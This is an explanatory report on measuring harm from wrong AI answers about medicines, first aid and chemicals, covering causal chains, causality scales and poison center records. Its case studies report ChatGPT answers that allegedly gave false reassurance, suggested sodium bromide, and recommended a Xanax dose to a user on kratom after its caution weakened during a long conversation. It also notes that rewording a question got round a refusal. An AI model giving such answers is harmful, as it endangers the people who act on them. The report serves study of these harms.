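# Measuring real-world harm from wrong AI advice on medicines, first aid and chemicals

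## What counts as harm from an AI answer

People who have doubled a dose of medicine, burned a hand or found a toddler holding an open bottle of cleaner used to look for advice in books, on the web or by telephone. Many now ask an AI answer engine, meaning a chatbot or a search summary that composes an answer instead of only listing pages, and some of the answers are plausible but wrong. An older source of advice is the poison center, a telephone service where toxicology specialists advise the public and clinicians on contact with harmful substances. US poison centers pool their coded case records in the National Poison Data System (NPDS), a continuing record of what callers swallowed, inhaled or touched. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people harmed by following an AI answer.

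Many people could be harmed this way. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). The widely repeated figure of 40 million people a day comes from an earlier OpenAI policy paper, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026), which also reported that health made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. Because one figure is weekly and the other daily, the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* reports that the company's consumer products receive over 50 million health questions a day. A Google executive said in March 2026 that Google receives about a billion health searches a day, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land, but not every search produces an AI answer.

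Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health policy research organization KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. These totals do not separate questions about doses, first aid or household chemicals from questions about lab results, diets and insurance.

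### From question to record

An injury that follows from an AI answer reaches a statistic only at the end of a chain of eight links.

1. Someone asks a question. The person at risk may be someone else, such as the asker's child or parent.
2. The answer is wrong in a way that matters. A wrong date for a drug's approval hurts nobody, while a misplaced decimal point in a dose can. OpenAI runs automated monitors for possible factual errors in health answers, and in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) it reported that the share of answers with at least one flag had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the share itself.
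3. The person believes the answer. Most users are disposed to: 95% of Pew's chatbot health users called the information at least somewhat helpful, and 69% of KFF's monthly users were confident that they could tell true from false in it.
4. The person acts on it, and staying at home counts as acting. A clinician might still catch the error at this point. In a KFF poll that Medical Brief's *Poll shows 50% of AI health query answers are problematic* cites, only 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.
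5. The person comes into contact with a substance, or goes without treatment for a contact or an injury that has already happened. Toxicologists call actual or suspected contact with a substance an exposure, whether or not it did any harm.
6. Injury follows. An exposure that causes illness or injury is a poisoning.
7. The person, or someone with them, contacts a poison center, a doctor or an emergency department.
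8. Someone there records the case, and records that an AI answer came before it.

Cases drop out at every link. Those that drop out up to the sixth link usually involve no injury, because the answer was right, the user doubted it, or the dose was too small to matter. In cases that drop out at the seventh or eighth link, the injury has already occurred but the evidence of it is lost. Underreporting, the share of real cases that never enter a given data system, arises entirely at these last two links.

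The chain can be put as a multiplication. Let N be the number of people who ask, and let each later letter stand for the share of people at one link who go on to the next: w for a dangerously wrong answer, b for belief, a for action, e for exposure or missed treatment, i for injury, c for contact with a service and r for a record that mentions the AI. Then

recorded cases = N × w × b × a × e × i × c × r

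An invented example shows how few injuries from wrong answers are recorded. Suppose that 100,000 people ask about a dose and 2% receive a dangerously wrong answer (2,000). Half of them believe it (1,000), and 40% of the believers act on it (400). Half of those take a harmful amount or don't get treatment for one already taken (200), and a fifth of these fall ill (40). A quarter of the sick contact a service (10), and in one of those ten cases a member of staff notes that the patient had asked a chatbot. The other 39 of the 40 injuries are missing from the count of harm linked to AI.

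A researcher who knew c and r could work back from the one recorded case to the 40. Without them, that record is consistent with many other possibilities, including one in which the AI was wrong far more often and users were far more sceptical. Grading a chatbot's replies to test questions is also not enough to estimate injuries, because it measures only w and leaves unknown four of the shares that lie between a wrong answer and an injury.

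### Three kinds of harm

The simplest kind is a harmful instruction, where the answer recommends something dangerous and the person would have been safe without doing it. For example, someone asks how to get mold off a shower wall, reads that bleach works better with vinegar, and breathes in the chlorine gas that the mixture gives off. *Using an AI chatbot for therapy or health advice?* (Santhanam, 2025) describes the best-known real case, in which a 60-year-old man poisoned himself with sodium bromide after ChatGPT suggested it as a replacement for table salt.

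False reassurance is advice that a dangerous situation is safe, which leads the person to delay care or never seek it. For example, a toddler swallows two of his grandfather's blood pressure tablets. His mother describes this to a chatbot, reads that two tablets are unlikely to hurt him, and puts him to bed.

Over-referral is the opposite case, in which the answer sends someone to a poison center or a hospital when there is no real danger. For example, a person might eat a yogurt one day past its date, ask an AI about it, and call a poison center because the reply is frightening. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c’est grave?* (2026), a report on French poison centers, quotes a real question about such a yogurt. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of anxious callers have been saturating the centers' lines since the summer. The caller loses a few minutes,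 while any serious harm falls on someone with a real emergency who cannot get through and who may never have used an AI.

Of these, false reassurance is the hardest to detect, largely because the exposure happens before anyone consults the AI. A harmful instruction tends to cause an unusual exposure. People rarely season food with sodium bromide by accident, so a doctor who finds bromide in a patient's blood has reason to ask where the idea came from. The toddler, however, had swallowed the tablets before anyone typed a question. If he later reaches a hospital, his record will show a small child and a grandparent's medicine, as thousands of other records do, and nothing in it will prompt a question about a chatbot. Everyday questions often come after the exposure too. *Asking AI ‘Is this dangerous?’ can carry real risks*, a California Poison Control System warning carried by Lassen News,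 lists an accidental double dose of Tylenol and a toddler who has chewed a houseplant among the things people now ask AI tools about.

False reassurance from an AI also makes harm less likely to be reported. A mother who believes that the tablets her son swallowed are safe has no reason to call a poison center, so more persuasive reassurance makes the center less likely to learn of the case. If he does fall ill, the tablets caused the illness, and the AI answer contributed by delaying treatment for some hours. A doctor must judge whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome before that delay can be called harmful.

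Reducing one of the two triage errors can also increase the other. A company can make its chatbot wrongly reassure fewer people by having it send more people to a doctor, but this adds to the load on emergency departments and poison centers. A chatbot may also be cautious with the wrong people. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* (2026) reported that outside experts commenting on a single test of ChatGPT Health warned of both false security in real emergencies and a surge in needless visits. If a count covered only one error, a company could improve its result by shifting harm to the other.

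### Compared with what

Attributable harm is harm that would not have happened if the person had not received the AI's answer. Showing that an injury followed a wrong answer is not enough to establish it, because that also requires working out what the person would have done without the answer.

In the toddler's case, whether the lost hours are attributable to the AI depends on what his mother would have done without it. If she would have called a poison center, they are, because a specialist would have asked which tablets he swallowed, when he swallowed them and how much he weighs, and might have sent him straight to a hospital. If she would have asked nobody and put him to bed, he would have lost the same hours, so the bad answer made no difference. If she would have searched the web, the answer's effect depends on which page she would have opened. The comparison with a web search is getting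 harder to make because, as Santhanam notes, a search now often returns an AI-generated summary above the list of sites, so she may have ended up relying on an AI anyway.

Survey answers give some idea of what people would realistically do without AI advice. In a West Health-Gallup survey of late 2025, 27% of people who had used AI for health information in the past month said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not (reported in HealthDay, 2026). For some of these people, the alternative was probably no professional advice at all. Others would have gone to social media. The computer scientist Reiter argues in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that moving from TikTok to ChatGPT or Gemini for health information probably improves safety.

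In the United States, poisoning differs from most of medicine because expert advice is free. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, but California's poison service is free and open around the clock, so neither the price of a doctor nor the hour explains why someone there would ask a chatbot first. People may not know of the line, or may avoid it. The service says it is a persistent misconception that a call leads automatically to an emergency room, and that its specialists often help callers manage at home. For swallowed tablets and splashed chemicals, people who asked an AI could realistically have called a poison center instead more often than the general surveys suggest, so AI advice has a higher standard to meet.

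Injuries prevented by good advice should be counted against the harm from bad advice. In a policy paper, OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned of a hypertensive crisis and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to a hospital, and has since recovered most of the sight in the affected eye. OpenAI chose this story, so it doesn't show how often such cases happen. Still, an answer that sends the right person to care does prevent injury. No one reports a poisoning that did not happen, so prevented injuries leave even less of a record than false reassurance does.

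Suppose that, in the invented example, 15 of the 40 injured people would have come to the same harm without the AI. The attributable harm is then 25 injuries. If good answers also spared 30 other people an injury, the net effect of the AI is five fewer injuries. Both figures are correct, and which one a study can measure depends on its method. Case reports can only draw on the 25, because they begin with someone who was hurt. A trend in total poisonings reflects only the net figure, so it would show a slight improvement even though AI answers had caused 25 injuries.

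### Counts, rates and ways of looking

The amount of harm we measure depends on whether we count exposures or poisonings. Many exposures turn out to be harmless, so counting them overstates injury. An AI that prompts more people to call a poison center about trivial contacts will also raise the count, even if no more people fall ill. Poisonings are closer to what most people mean by harm, but they leave out some injuries, such as a kitchen burn that becomes infected after bad first-aid advice. The burn involves no toxic substance, and a poison center may never hear about it.

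A count is the number of cases, and a rate is that number divided by the number of people or questions at risk. The difference is easy to underestimate when use is growing quickly. ChatGPT's weekly health users rose from 230 million in January 2026 to more than 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. If injuries had also risen by 30% over those months, the count would look alarming, but the rate would have stayed about the same. These user figures are only a rough guide, because OpenAI was still citing 230 million in mid-June, five weeks before it announced 300 million, so nobody outside the company can tell when the growth happened.

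It is also the wrong denominator. A rate of dosing injuries needs the number of dosing questions, preferably broken down by the age of the person who will take the medicine, because use varies widely with age. Pew found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those 65 and over. A company can produce roughly this kind of breakdown. Richardson, Schoenegger and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot by what people wanted to know and whom the question was about.

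The number of harms counted depends on how cases are found. Passive surveillance counts only the cases that people choose to report. Poison center records are largely passive, since the center learns of a case only if somebody calls, and so are the public websites that collect stories of AI harm. Reiter points out that the United Kingdom and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices but have no comparable rule for chatbots, and that most people have never heard of the websites. Such reports can show that a kind of harm occurs but not how often, because a rise in reports may reflect more injuries or only more publicity.

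Active surveillance means looking for cases systematically, for example by following up a sample of users a week after they asked about a medicine, or by searching the notes of every patient in a health service for mentions of a chatbot. It costs more and raises privacy concerns, but the investigator knows how many people were in the sample and can therefore calculate a rate. A search of clinical notes finds only the patients who mentioned the chatbot to a clinician who then wrote it down. Only the follow-up of users could reach people who never sought help, such as a mother who put her son to bed and didn't call anyone.

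## Single cases and how causation is judged in them

Unless somebody follows up users in this way, evidence of harm comes from single cases reported by a doctor, a journalist or a lawyer. The two best-documented cases are missing different evidence. In one, doctors measured the poison in a man's blood but never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. In the other, a news site reviewed 18 months of a young man's conversations, but he had died and could not explain which answers he had acted on.

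### A man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, August 2025), describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had poisoned himself by eating sodium bromide in place of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months.

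Bromism, the illness that follows long-term intake of bromide, was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide. Doctors now think it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions at the time. It became rare after the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated the use of bromide between 1975 and 1989. A few cases still occur, from supplements, sedatives and products that people buy online.

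The first clue was a blood test in which the man's sodium was normal at 141 mmol/L but his chloride appeared to be 126, well above the normal maximum of 108. Doctors routinely subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium to get the anion gap, which is normally positive. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. A result like this suggests that the laboratory's instrument has counted something else as chloride, and the type of electrode that most laboratories use reads high levels of bromide as chloride. The doctors consulted a poison center, ruled out other explanations and settled on bromism as the most likely cause. A dedicated test eventually put his bromide level at 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper reference limit of 7.3.

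On his first day in the hospital, he became more paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to escape. The doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him intravenous fluids and an antipsychotic drug. He stayed for three weeks. They tapered him off the antipsychotic before he went home, and he was still well two weeks later.

Nobody learned that he had used ChatGPT until he began to recover. On arrival he had not mentioned taking any medicine or supplement. Once he was calmer, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide can replace chloride, and ordered sodium bromide online. The doctors add that the answer was probably about other uses,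 such as cleaning.

The doctors had no access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, and they write that they will never know for certain what he read. Popular versions of the story leave this out and say that ChatGPT recommended bromide as a seasoning. The doctors inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. OpenAI did not dispute the case when a reporter asked about it. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms of service under which nobody should use ChatGPT to diagnose or treat a health condition.

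In the doctors' account, the poison center gave its advice before anyone had heard about the man's use of ChatGPT. A record opened with that call would have described only a bromide exposure, unless someone later added ChatGPT's role. Psychiatric Times (2025) gives a different order, in which the laboratory results made sense only after the man's regular bromide use came to light. The original report is the better authority, and the discrepancy shows how even a well-known case can become less exact as others retell it.

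### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student, died of an overdose at his family's home in San Jose, California, on May 31, 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, later found his conversations with ChatGPT and gave 18 months of logs to a news site. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) describes them in detail.

In November 2023 Nelson asked how much kratom, a plant product widely sold as a painkiller, would get him high without an overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and directed him to a health professional. By 2025 the refusals had become much easier to get around. That February he asked whether he could combine a high dose of Xanax, a prescription sedative, with cannabis, and ChatGPT told him this was unsafe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it suggested a limit for the Xanax and a type of cannabis. In other conversations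 it planned his recreational use of cough syrup and praised his judgment.

Two weeks before he died, someone who was apparently a friend used his account to tell ChatGPT that he had taken 185 Xanax tablets. ChatGPT called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours of questions, its advice became less cautious. It told him that Xanax could reduce nausea from kratom. Later, when he seemed to have taken both drugs, he asked whether they could blur his vision and added that he did not want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT said the blurred vision was a side effect that would probably pass. Both drugs depress the central nervous system, and together they can stop a person's breathing.

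Shortly after midnight on the day he died, Nelson wrote that he had taken 15 grams of kratom and asked whether a little Xanax would help with the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken another depressant, such as alcohol. But it also recommended 0.25 to 0.5 mg of Xanax if his symptoms felt intense, and offered to discuss adding Benadryl if he still felt sick an hour later. His mother found him not breathing early that afternoon.

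The toxicology report attributed his death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which had probably depressed his nervous system until he suffocated. His blood alcohol was 0.125%, about one and a half times the usual US limit for driving. SFGATE concluded from this that he had not followed ChatGPT's advice. It also said he might have taken 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom, which he had asked about at the start of the same conversation. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of another depressant to someone using kratom.

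Nelson's mother and stepfather sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). They accuse ChatGPT of coaching him to mix the drugs and recommending a lethal dose, according to a press release from their lawyers (Tech Justice Law, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*). One of the lawyers adds that ChatGPT did this without even the most basic warning. His mother later told the US Congress that ChatGPT had assured him the combination was safe, according to a September 2026 report in Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper.

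The last conversation, as SFGATE describes it, does not fit either statement, because it contains a warning. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), the family's own complaint mentions another warning from the same conversation, in which ChatGPT described mixing sedatives to reach a drowsy high as "how people stop breathing". The family's stronger argument is that ChatGPT contradicted itself by naming the danger and then suggesting a dose anyway. They also blame the product's design, including a memory feature that had stored that their son had a severe substance use disorder.

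OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and told SFGATE that its models are designed to refuse or safely handle requests for harmful content. After the family sued, the company told The Verge, according to AI Directory, that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

News reports disagree even about basic numbers such as the amount of kratom, which SFGATE gives as 15 grams and PPC Land as 15 milligrams. Grams are far more plausible, because people usually take kratom powder by the gram. But because reports can conflict like this, anyone judging such a case needs the log itself.

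### Cases that rest on lawsuits

Several other cases have become public through lawsuits. A complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiff chooses which messages to quote. These cases are still useful because they involve kinds of harm not seen in the bromide poisoning or Nelson's death.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, survived blood clots in both lungs in July 2025. His lawyers say in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) that he had been asking ChatGPT about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. It told him these were not yet serious and encouraged him to stay in a recliner and move as little as possible. Hours before he collapsed, he described a tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was very likely nothing dangerous. According to the complaint, his doctors said that immobility had probably brought on the clots.

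If these allegations are right, Winters received both a harmful instruction (keep still) and false reassurance (no need for a doctor). The complaint also contains some mixed evidence about what he would have done without ChatGPT. His relatives were urging him to seek care, which suggests that he might have gone, but he had spent years seeing doctors who largely dismissed his symptoms, so he might have stayed at home anyway. No toxic substance was involved, so a poison center would have had no reason to hear of him.

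The parents of a young woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A blood test could show that she had too little of the medicine in her body, but that alone would not prove that the low level caused her death, because people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking their medicine.

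David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). The illness could also partly explain the conversations, because a person whose mental health is getting worse may turn to a chatbot more often and trust his doctor less.

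### Judging whether a substance caused an illness

Doctors and drug regulators have long used structured methods to decide whether a medicine caused a particular patient's illness. The best known is the Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981 for suspected drug reactions. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, and any "don't know" scores zero. The last column of the table applies the questions to the bromide case, using the facts in the doctors' report.

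| Question | Yes | No | Bromide case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event come after the person took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did the person improve after stopping the drug or receiving an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction return when the person took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone have produced the reaction? | −1 | +2 | +2 or −1 |
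| Did the reaction return when the person took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find the drug in the body at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the severity rise or fall with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the person reacted in a similar way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The bromide case scores 8 if the assessor sees no other adequate explanation for the psychosis. But the man also had a very restrictive diet and was short of vitamin B12, and a severe lack of B12 can itself cause psychosis. An assessor who thought this could have been enough to cause it would score the case 5. Both scores count as "probable". For the case to reach "definite", the doctors would in practice have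 had to give him bromide again and watch him fall ill, which no doctor would do.

The scale fits Nelson's death less well, because it examines one drug at a time and he had taken at least three substances. If an assessor scores Xanax alone, the alcohol and kratom count as possible alternative causes and lower the score, even though the danger came from combining them.

The WHO-UMC system relies on judgment instead of points. Its name refers to the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which supports the WHO's international program for monitoring drug safety. An assessor chooses one of six categories:

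- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug explains the event, the patient responds as expected when the drug is stopped, and the event is a specific, recognized effect. If necessary, a second exposure has produced the same effect.
- **Probable:** other explanations are unlikely and the response to stopping the drug is reasonable. The assessor does not need a second exposure.
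- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor needs more data, or is still examining them.
- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it.

The man's bromide level and his recovery would support "certain", or "probable" if the assessor gave weight to his vitamin deficiencies.

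US poison centers use a third method, for deaths only. Reviewers read the available clinical, autopsy and laboratory evidence and rate how much the substances contributed to the death. They can rate the substances as undoubtedly responsible, probably responsible, contributory, probably not responsible or clearly not responsible, or rate their contribution as unknown. "Contributory" means that the substances would not have killed the person on their own but did so together with other factors. The centers also rank the substances in a case by their likely importance. This method suits a death like Nelson's better than the Naranjo scale does, because reviewers can rate alcohol, Xanax and kratom together. Based on the published toxicology, they would probably rate the substances in his case as undoubtedly or probably responsible.

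With each of these methods, the assessor starts from a substance that someone took and works forward to the illness or death. None of them covers where the person got the idea of taking it. The man's Naranjo score would be the same if he had got the idea of taking bromide from an old chemistry book.

### Judging whether the advice caused the exposure

Only some of the questions on the Naranjo scale still apply when "drug" is replaced with "answer". An assessor can still ask whether the exposure came after the answer, and whether the person had other sources. The questions about stopping and restarting the drug no longer make sense, because nobody can take back an answer that someone has read and then observe what they do. The assessor needs different evidence, starting with the conversation.

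A full log shows what the person asked and what the AI replied, including any warnings. A screenshot of a dose may leave out a warning three messages earlier. But even in a full log, what people told the chatbot may not be what they did. Part of Nelson's log was apparently typed by a friend, and SFGATE described the 185 tablets mentioned there as an almost unbelievable amount.

The model version matters because the same product name covers many different systems. If a record gives only "ChatGPT", investigators cannot tell whether the company has already fixed a fault. The date and time of the conversation are almost as important, because they help to identify the version and show whether the person read the answer before taking the substance. If the person took the substance first, the answer cannot have caused the exposure, although it may have delayed treatment.

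The assessor then has to compare the advice with what the person did. A person who takes ten times the dose given in an answer hasn't followed it, but may still have been encouraged by it. Pill counts, receipts and blood levels can help show how much someone took. In Nelson's case, the Xanax level in his blood would help show whether he took roughly the amount ChatGPT suggested or far more.

Investigators have a harder time reconstructing what else the person read or heard. Browser history, messages to friends and an interview can show whether the same idea came from a forum, a label or a relative. The hardest judgment is what the person would have done without the answer. Past behavior is often the best guide. A person would probably have taken a combination again if they had already taken it several times, but is unlikely to have ordered a chemical unprompted if they had never heard of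 it.

| Evidence | Bromide case | Sam Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | None; only the patient's recollection | 18 months of logs, which SFGATE reviewed |
| Model version | ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, inferred from dates | GPT-4o, according to the complaint |
| Order of events | ChatGPT, then three months of bromide, by his own account | Kratom came before the final question; timing of the alcohol and Xanax unclear |
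| Advice followed? | Unclear, as the answer may have been about cleaning | Not fully, as he combined Xanax with alcohol |
| Other sources | Had read about the harms of salt; otherwise unknown | Largely unknown |
| Likely behavior without the answer | Already set on avoiding chloride, but might not have thought of bromide | Already a heavy drug user, but might not have taken Xanax that night |

The evidence that ChatGPT led the man to bromide depends on his memory, and he gave his account while recovering from a psychosis. The account is still believable, because eating sodium bromide is such an unusual idea that it must have come from somewhere, and the doctors' own test showed that ChatGPT could suggest it. The doctors also thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have done so. But a web search might have suggested it, since he was looking for a replacement for chloride and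 bromide is chemically similar. In WHO-UMC terms, the link between the advice and the exposure is "possible". A stricter assessor could call it "unassessable", because settling the matter would require the missing log, which nobody expects to recover.

The answer may also have been correct. If ChatGPT said that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning, the statement was reasonable and the man misapplied it. Any resulting harm would still be attributable to the AI in the sense used here, because it would not have happened without the answer, but a study that graded the answer for accuracy might find no error.

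Nelson's logs leave little doubt about what ChatGPT told him, but they do not show how much difference it made. He had taken the kratom before he asked his last question, so the reply cannot have led him to take it. He also had alcohol in his blood, although ChatGPT had told him not to combine it with Xanax. The reply could therefore have prompted only his use of Xanax, and even that is uncertain, because he seems to have mixed Xanax with kratom two weeks earlier. ChatGPT had recommended Xanax for the same nausea that time too, so an assessor who looks only at the last night may miss the conversation that gave him the idea.

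The family claims more broadly that months of encouragement made his drug use more dangerous. The logs are consistent with this, but also with a young man who was already using drugs heavily and wanted information about them. When ChatGPT refused to tell him a kratom dose in 2023, he replied "Hopefully I don't overdose then", which suggests that a refusal alone would not have stopped him. If the poison centers' rating applied to advice, ChatGPT's part in his death could defensibly be rated "contributory" but not "undoubtedly responsible".

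The judgement also depends on what the assessor compares the answer with. A good reply that night would have told him to take no Xanax and to get help, which might have saved his life. The actual reply was therefore a missed chance to prevent a death, but he might still have died if he had never asked. More deaths will be counted as preventable by a good answer than as caused by the AI's answers, so a study needs to make clear which it is reporting.

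Before a case can enter a count of attributable harm, an assessor has to combine both judgments. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the assessor is 95% sure that bromide caused the man's illness and 60% sure that he would not have eaten it without ChatGPT. The probability that the illness was attributable to ChatGPT is then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. Complete certainty about the bromide would raise this only to 0.60, so more laboratory work would add little here, but finding the man's conversation with ChatGPT could change the result a great deal.

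### Why asking the chatbot again proves little

When the chat log is missing, investigators can put the same question to the chatbot and see how it replies. The doctors in the bromide case did this, and a version of ChatGPT that the man may have used mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. Their test shows that this version could give such an answer, but not that the man received it.

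A later test provides even weaker evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. This is reassuring for people who ask now, but it is almost no evidence of what the man read. Companies had replaced the models several times by then, and newer models may have learned from articles about the case, which had been in the news for more than a year.

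Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give a safe answer and a dangerous one to the same question. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time, and a set of 20 tests will still miss it about 12% of the time (0.9^20). A tester who keeps asking until something alarming appears has shown that the model can give that answer, but not that it was likely to.

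Small differences in wording can change an answer too. The doctors asked what chloride can be replaced with, and nobody knows whether the man's question mentioned food. If it did, a reply recommending bromide would be a much worse error than the reply the doctors got.

For a user with a long history, like Nelson, repeating the final question word for word would not be enough to reproduce the answer. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and according to SFGATE, the storage for Nelson's history was full by the time he died. The same question from a new account might well produce a refusal. OpenAI has also acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. A convincing test would have to be run many times with the same version of the model, the whole conversation and the stored memories. Outsiders cannot do this with a version that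 OpenAI has withdrawn, so the original log is far better evidence than any attempt to recreate it.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

One well-supported case is enough to show that a type of harm happens. Unlike totals, case reports can also show how it happens. The bromide report describes a chatbot that did not ask why someone wanted to replace chloride, which a developer can try to fix. Nelson's logs show safety advice weakening over a single conversation. A test of first questions alone would have missed this, because ChatGPT's first reply about the 185 tablets was good.

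The number of case reports is a very poor measure of how often people are harmed. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, and the bromide case combined a nearly forgotten illness with a new technology. A second identical case would be harder to publish. A parent who gave a child twice the right dose of fever medicine on a chatbot's advice would probably never appear in a journal, even if this happened every day.

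Lawsuits select cases differently because they require a serious injury, someone willing to sue and, usually, a surviving conversation. Nelson's mother, an attorney, estimated that she had spent more than 40 hours going through his account. When SFGATE first reported the story, she said she did not have the energy to sue, but she later sued. Other families may never look at a relative's account, or may be unable to open it. Incident databases that list these cases have the same selection bias, since they depend largely on what journalists and courts have made public.

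Dividing the known cases by the hundreds of millions of people who ask chatbots about their health would produce a tiny and meaningless rate, because the total number of injuries is unknown. Nelson's death could easily have been left out of any count of harm linked to AI. The toxicology report listed alcohol, Xanax and kratom, and on that evidence alone he was another young man who had died from mixing drugs. His mother learned about the final conversation only the following week, when she opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details.

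## How a poison center call becomes a data record

A case report or lawsuit covers one person, while US poison centers record about two million people a year in a standard coded form, whether or not anyone was hurt. In 2024 they handled 2,092,689 human exposures and 285,736 requests for information, according to America's Poison Centers (2026), the association that owns the National Poison Data System (NPDS). *National poison center statistics, 2024* gives the rate as about six exposures per 1,000 residents, or one every 15 seconds. The association counts 53 centers, but the statistics page gives 55, the number in 2022.

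These full-year figures are from the 2024 report, the latest listed in America's Poison Centers' *Annual Reports* in late August 2026. The association usually publishes each year's report the following December, so the 2025 report is due in December 2026. The totals leave out people who used webPOISONCONTROL, an online tool that gives advice without a phone call.

### One call, from the first question to the yearly lock

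In an invented example, a father asks a chatbot on a Tuesday evening in March 2026 how much children's acetaminophen to give his three-year-old daughter, who has a fever. The chatbot answers 10 mL. He gives her that amount, then reads the box, which lists 5 mL for a child of her weight. He calls the Poison Help line and reaches his regional poison center.

The person who answers the call is most likely a nurse or pharmacist. According to the *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023), a specialist must work at least 1,200 hours in a center and handle 2,000 human exposures before taking the national certification exam. Physicians who specialize in toxicology provide medical direction.

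The specialist asks what the girl swallowed, how much, when, how old she is, what she weighs and how she seems now. The medicine contains 160 mg in 5 mL, so the girl has had 320 mg. She weighs 14 kg, which makes the dose about 23 mg per kilogram. The American Association of Poison Control Centers' *NPDS Coding Users' Manual* (2014), which contains the centers' coding rules, gives the example of a child who has swallowed up to 80 mg per kilogram of acetaminophen, from which the center expects at worst a mild stomach upset. The girl's dose is lower than that, so she can stay at home.

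The father says she vomited a few minutes ago, so the specialist arranges to call back in two hours. If she had no symptoms, the specialist could close the case at once.

She has been typing the record during the conversation. Each center uses one of five record systems, which all send cases to the national database automatically. The median upload time is now 4.97 minutes, according to America's Poison Centers' *National Poison Data System*. The *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System Poison Control* gives an average of 9.52 minutes for 2016. Software compares the incoming cases with counts from earlier years and emails an alert to toxicologists if something looks unusual. The father's call will not trigger an alert, because calls about double doses of fever medicine are common.

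At about ten o'clock the specialist calls back. The girl is asleep and has not vomited again. Drowsiness is on the list of symptoms, but the manual excludes appropriate sleep, so the specialist does not code it. The specialist then closes the case, which means the center needs no further follow-up or can't get more information. Most cases close within a few hours, but one involving a complicated hospital stay or a death can stay open for months.

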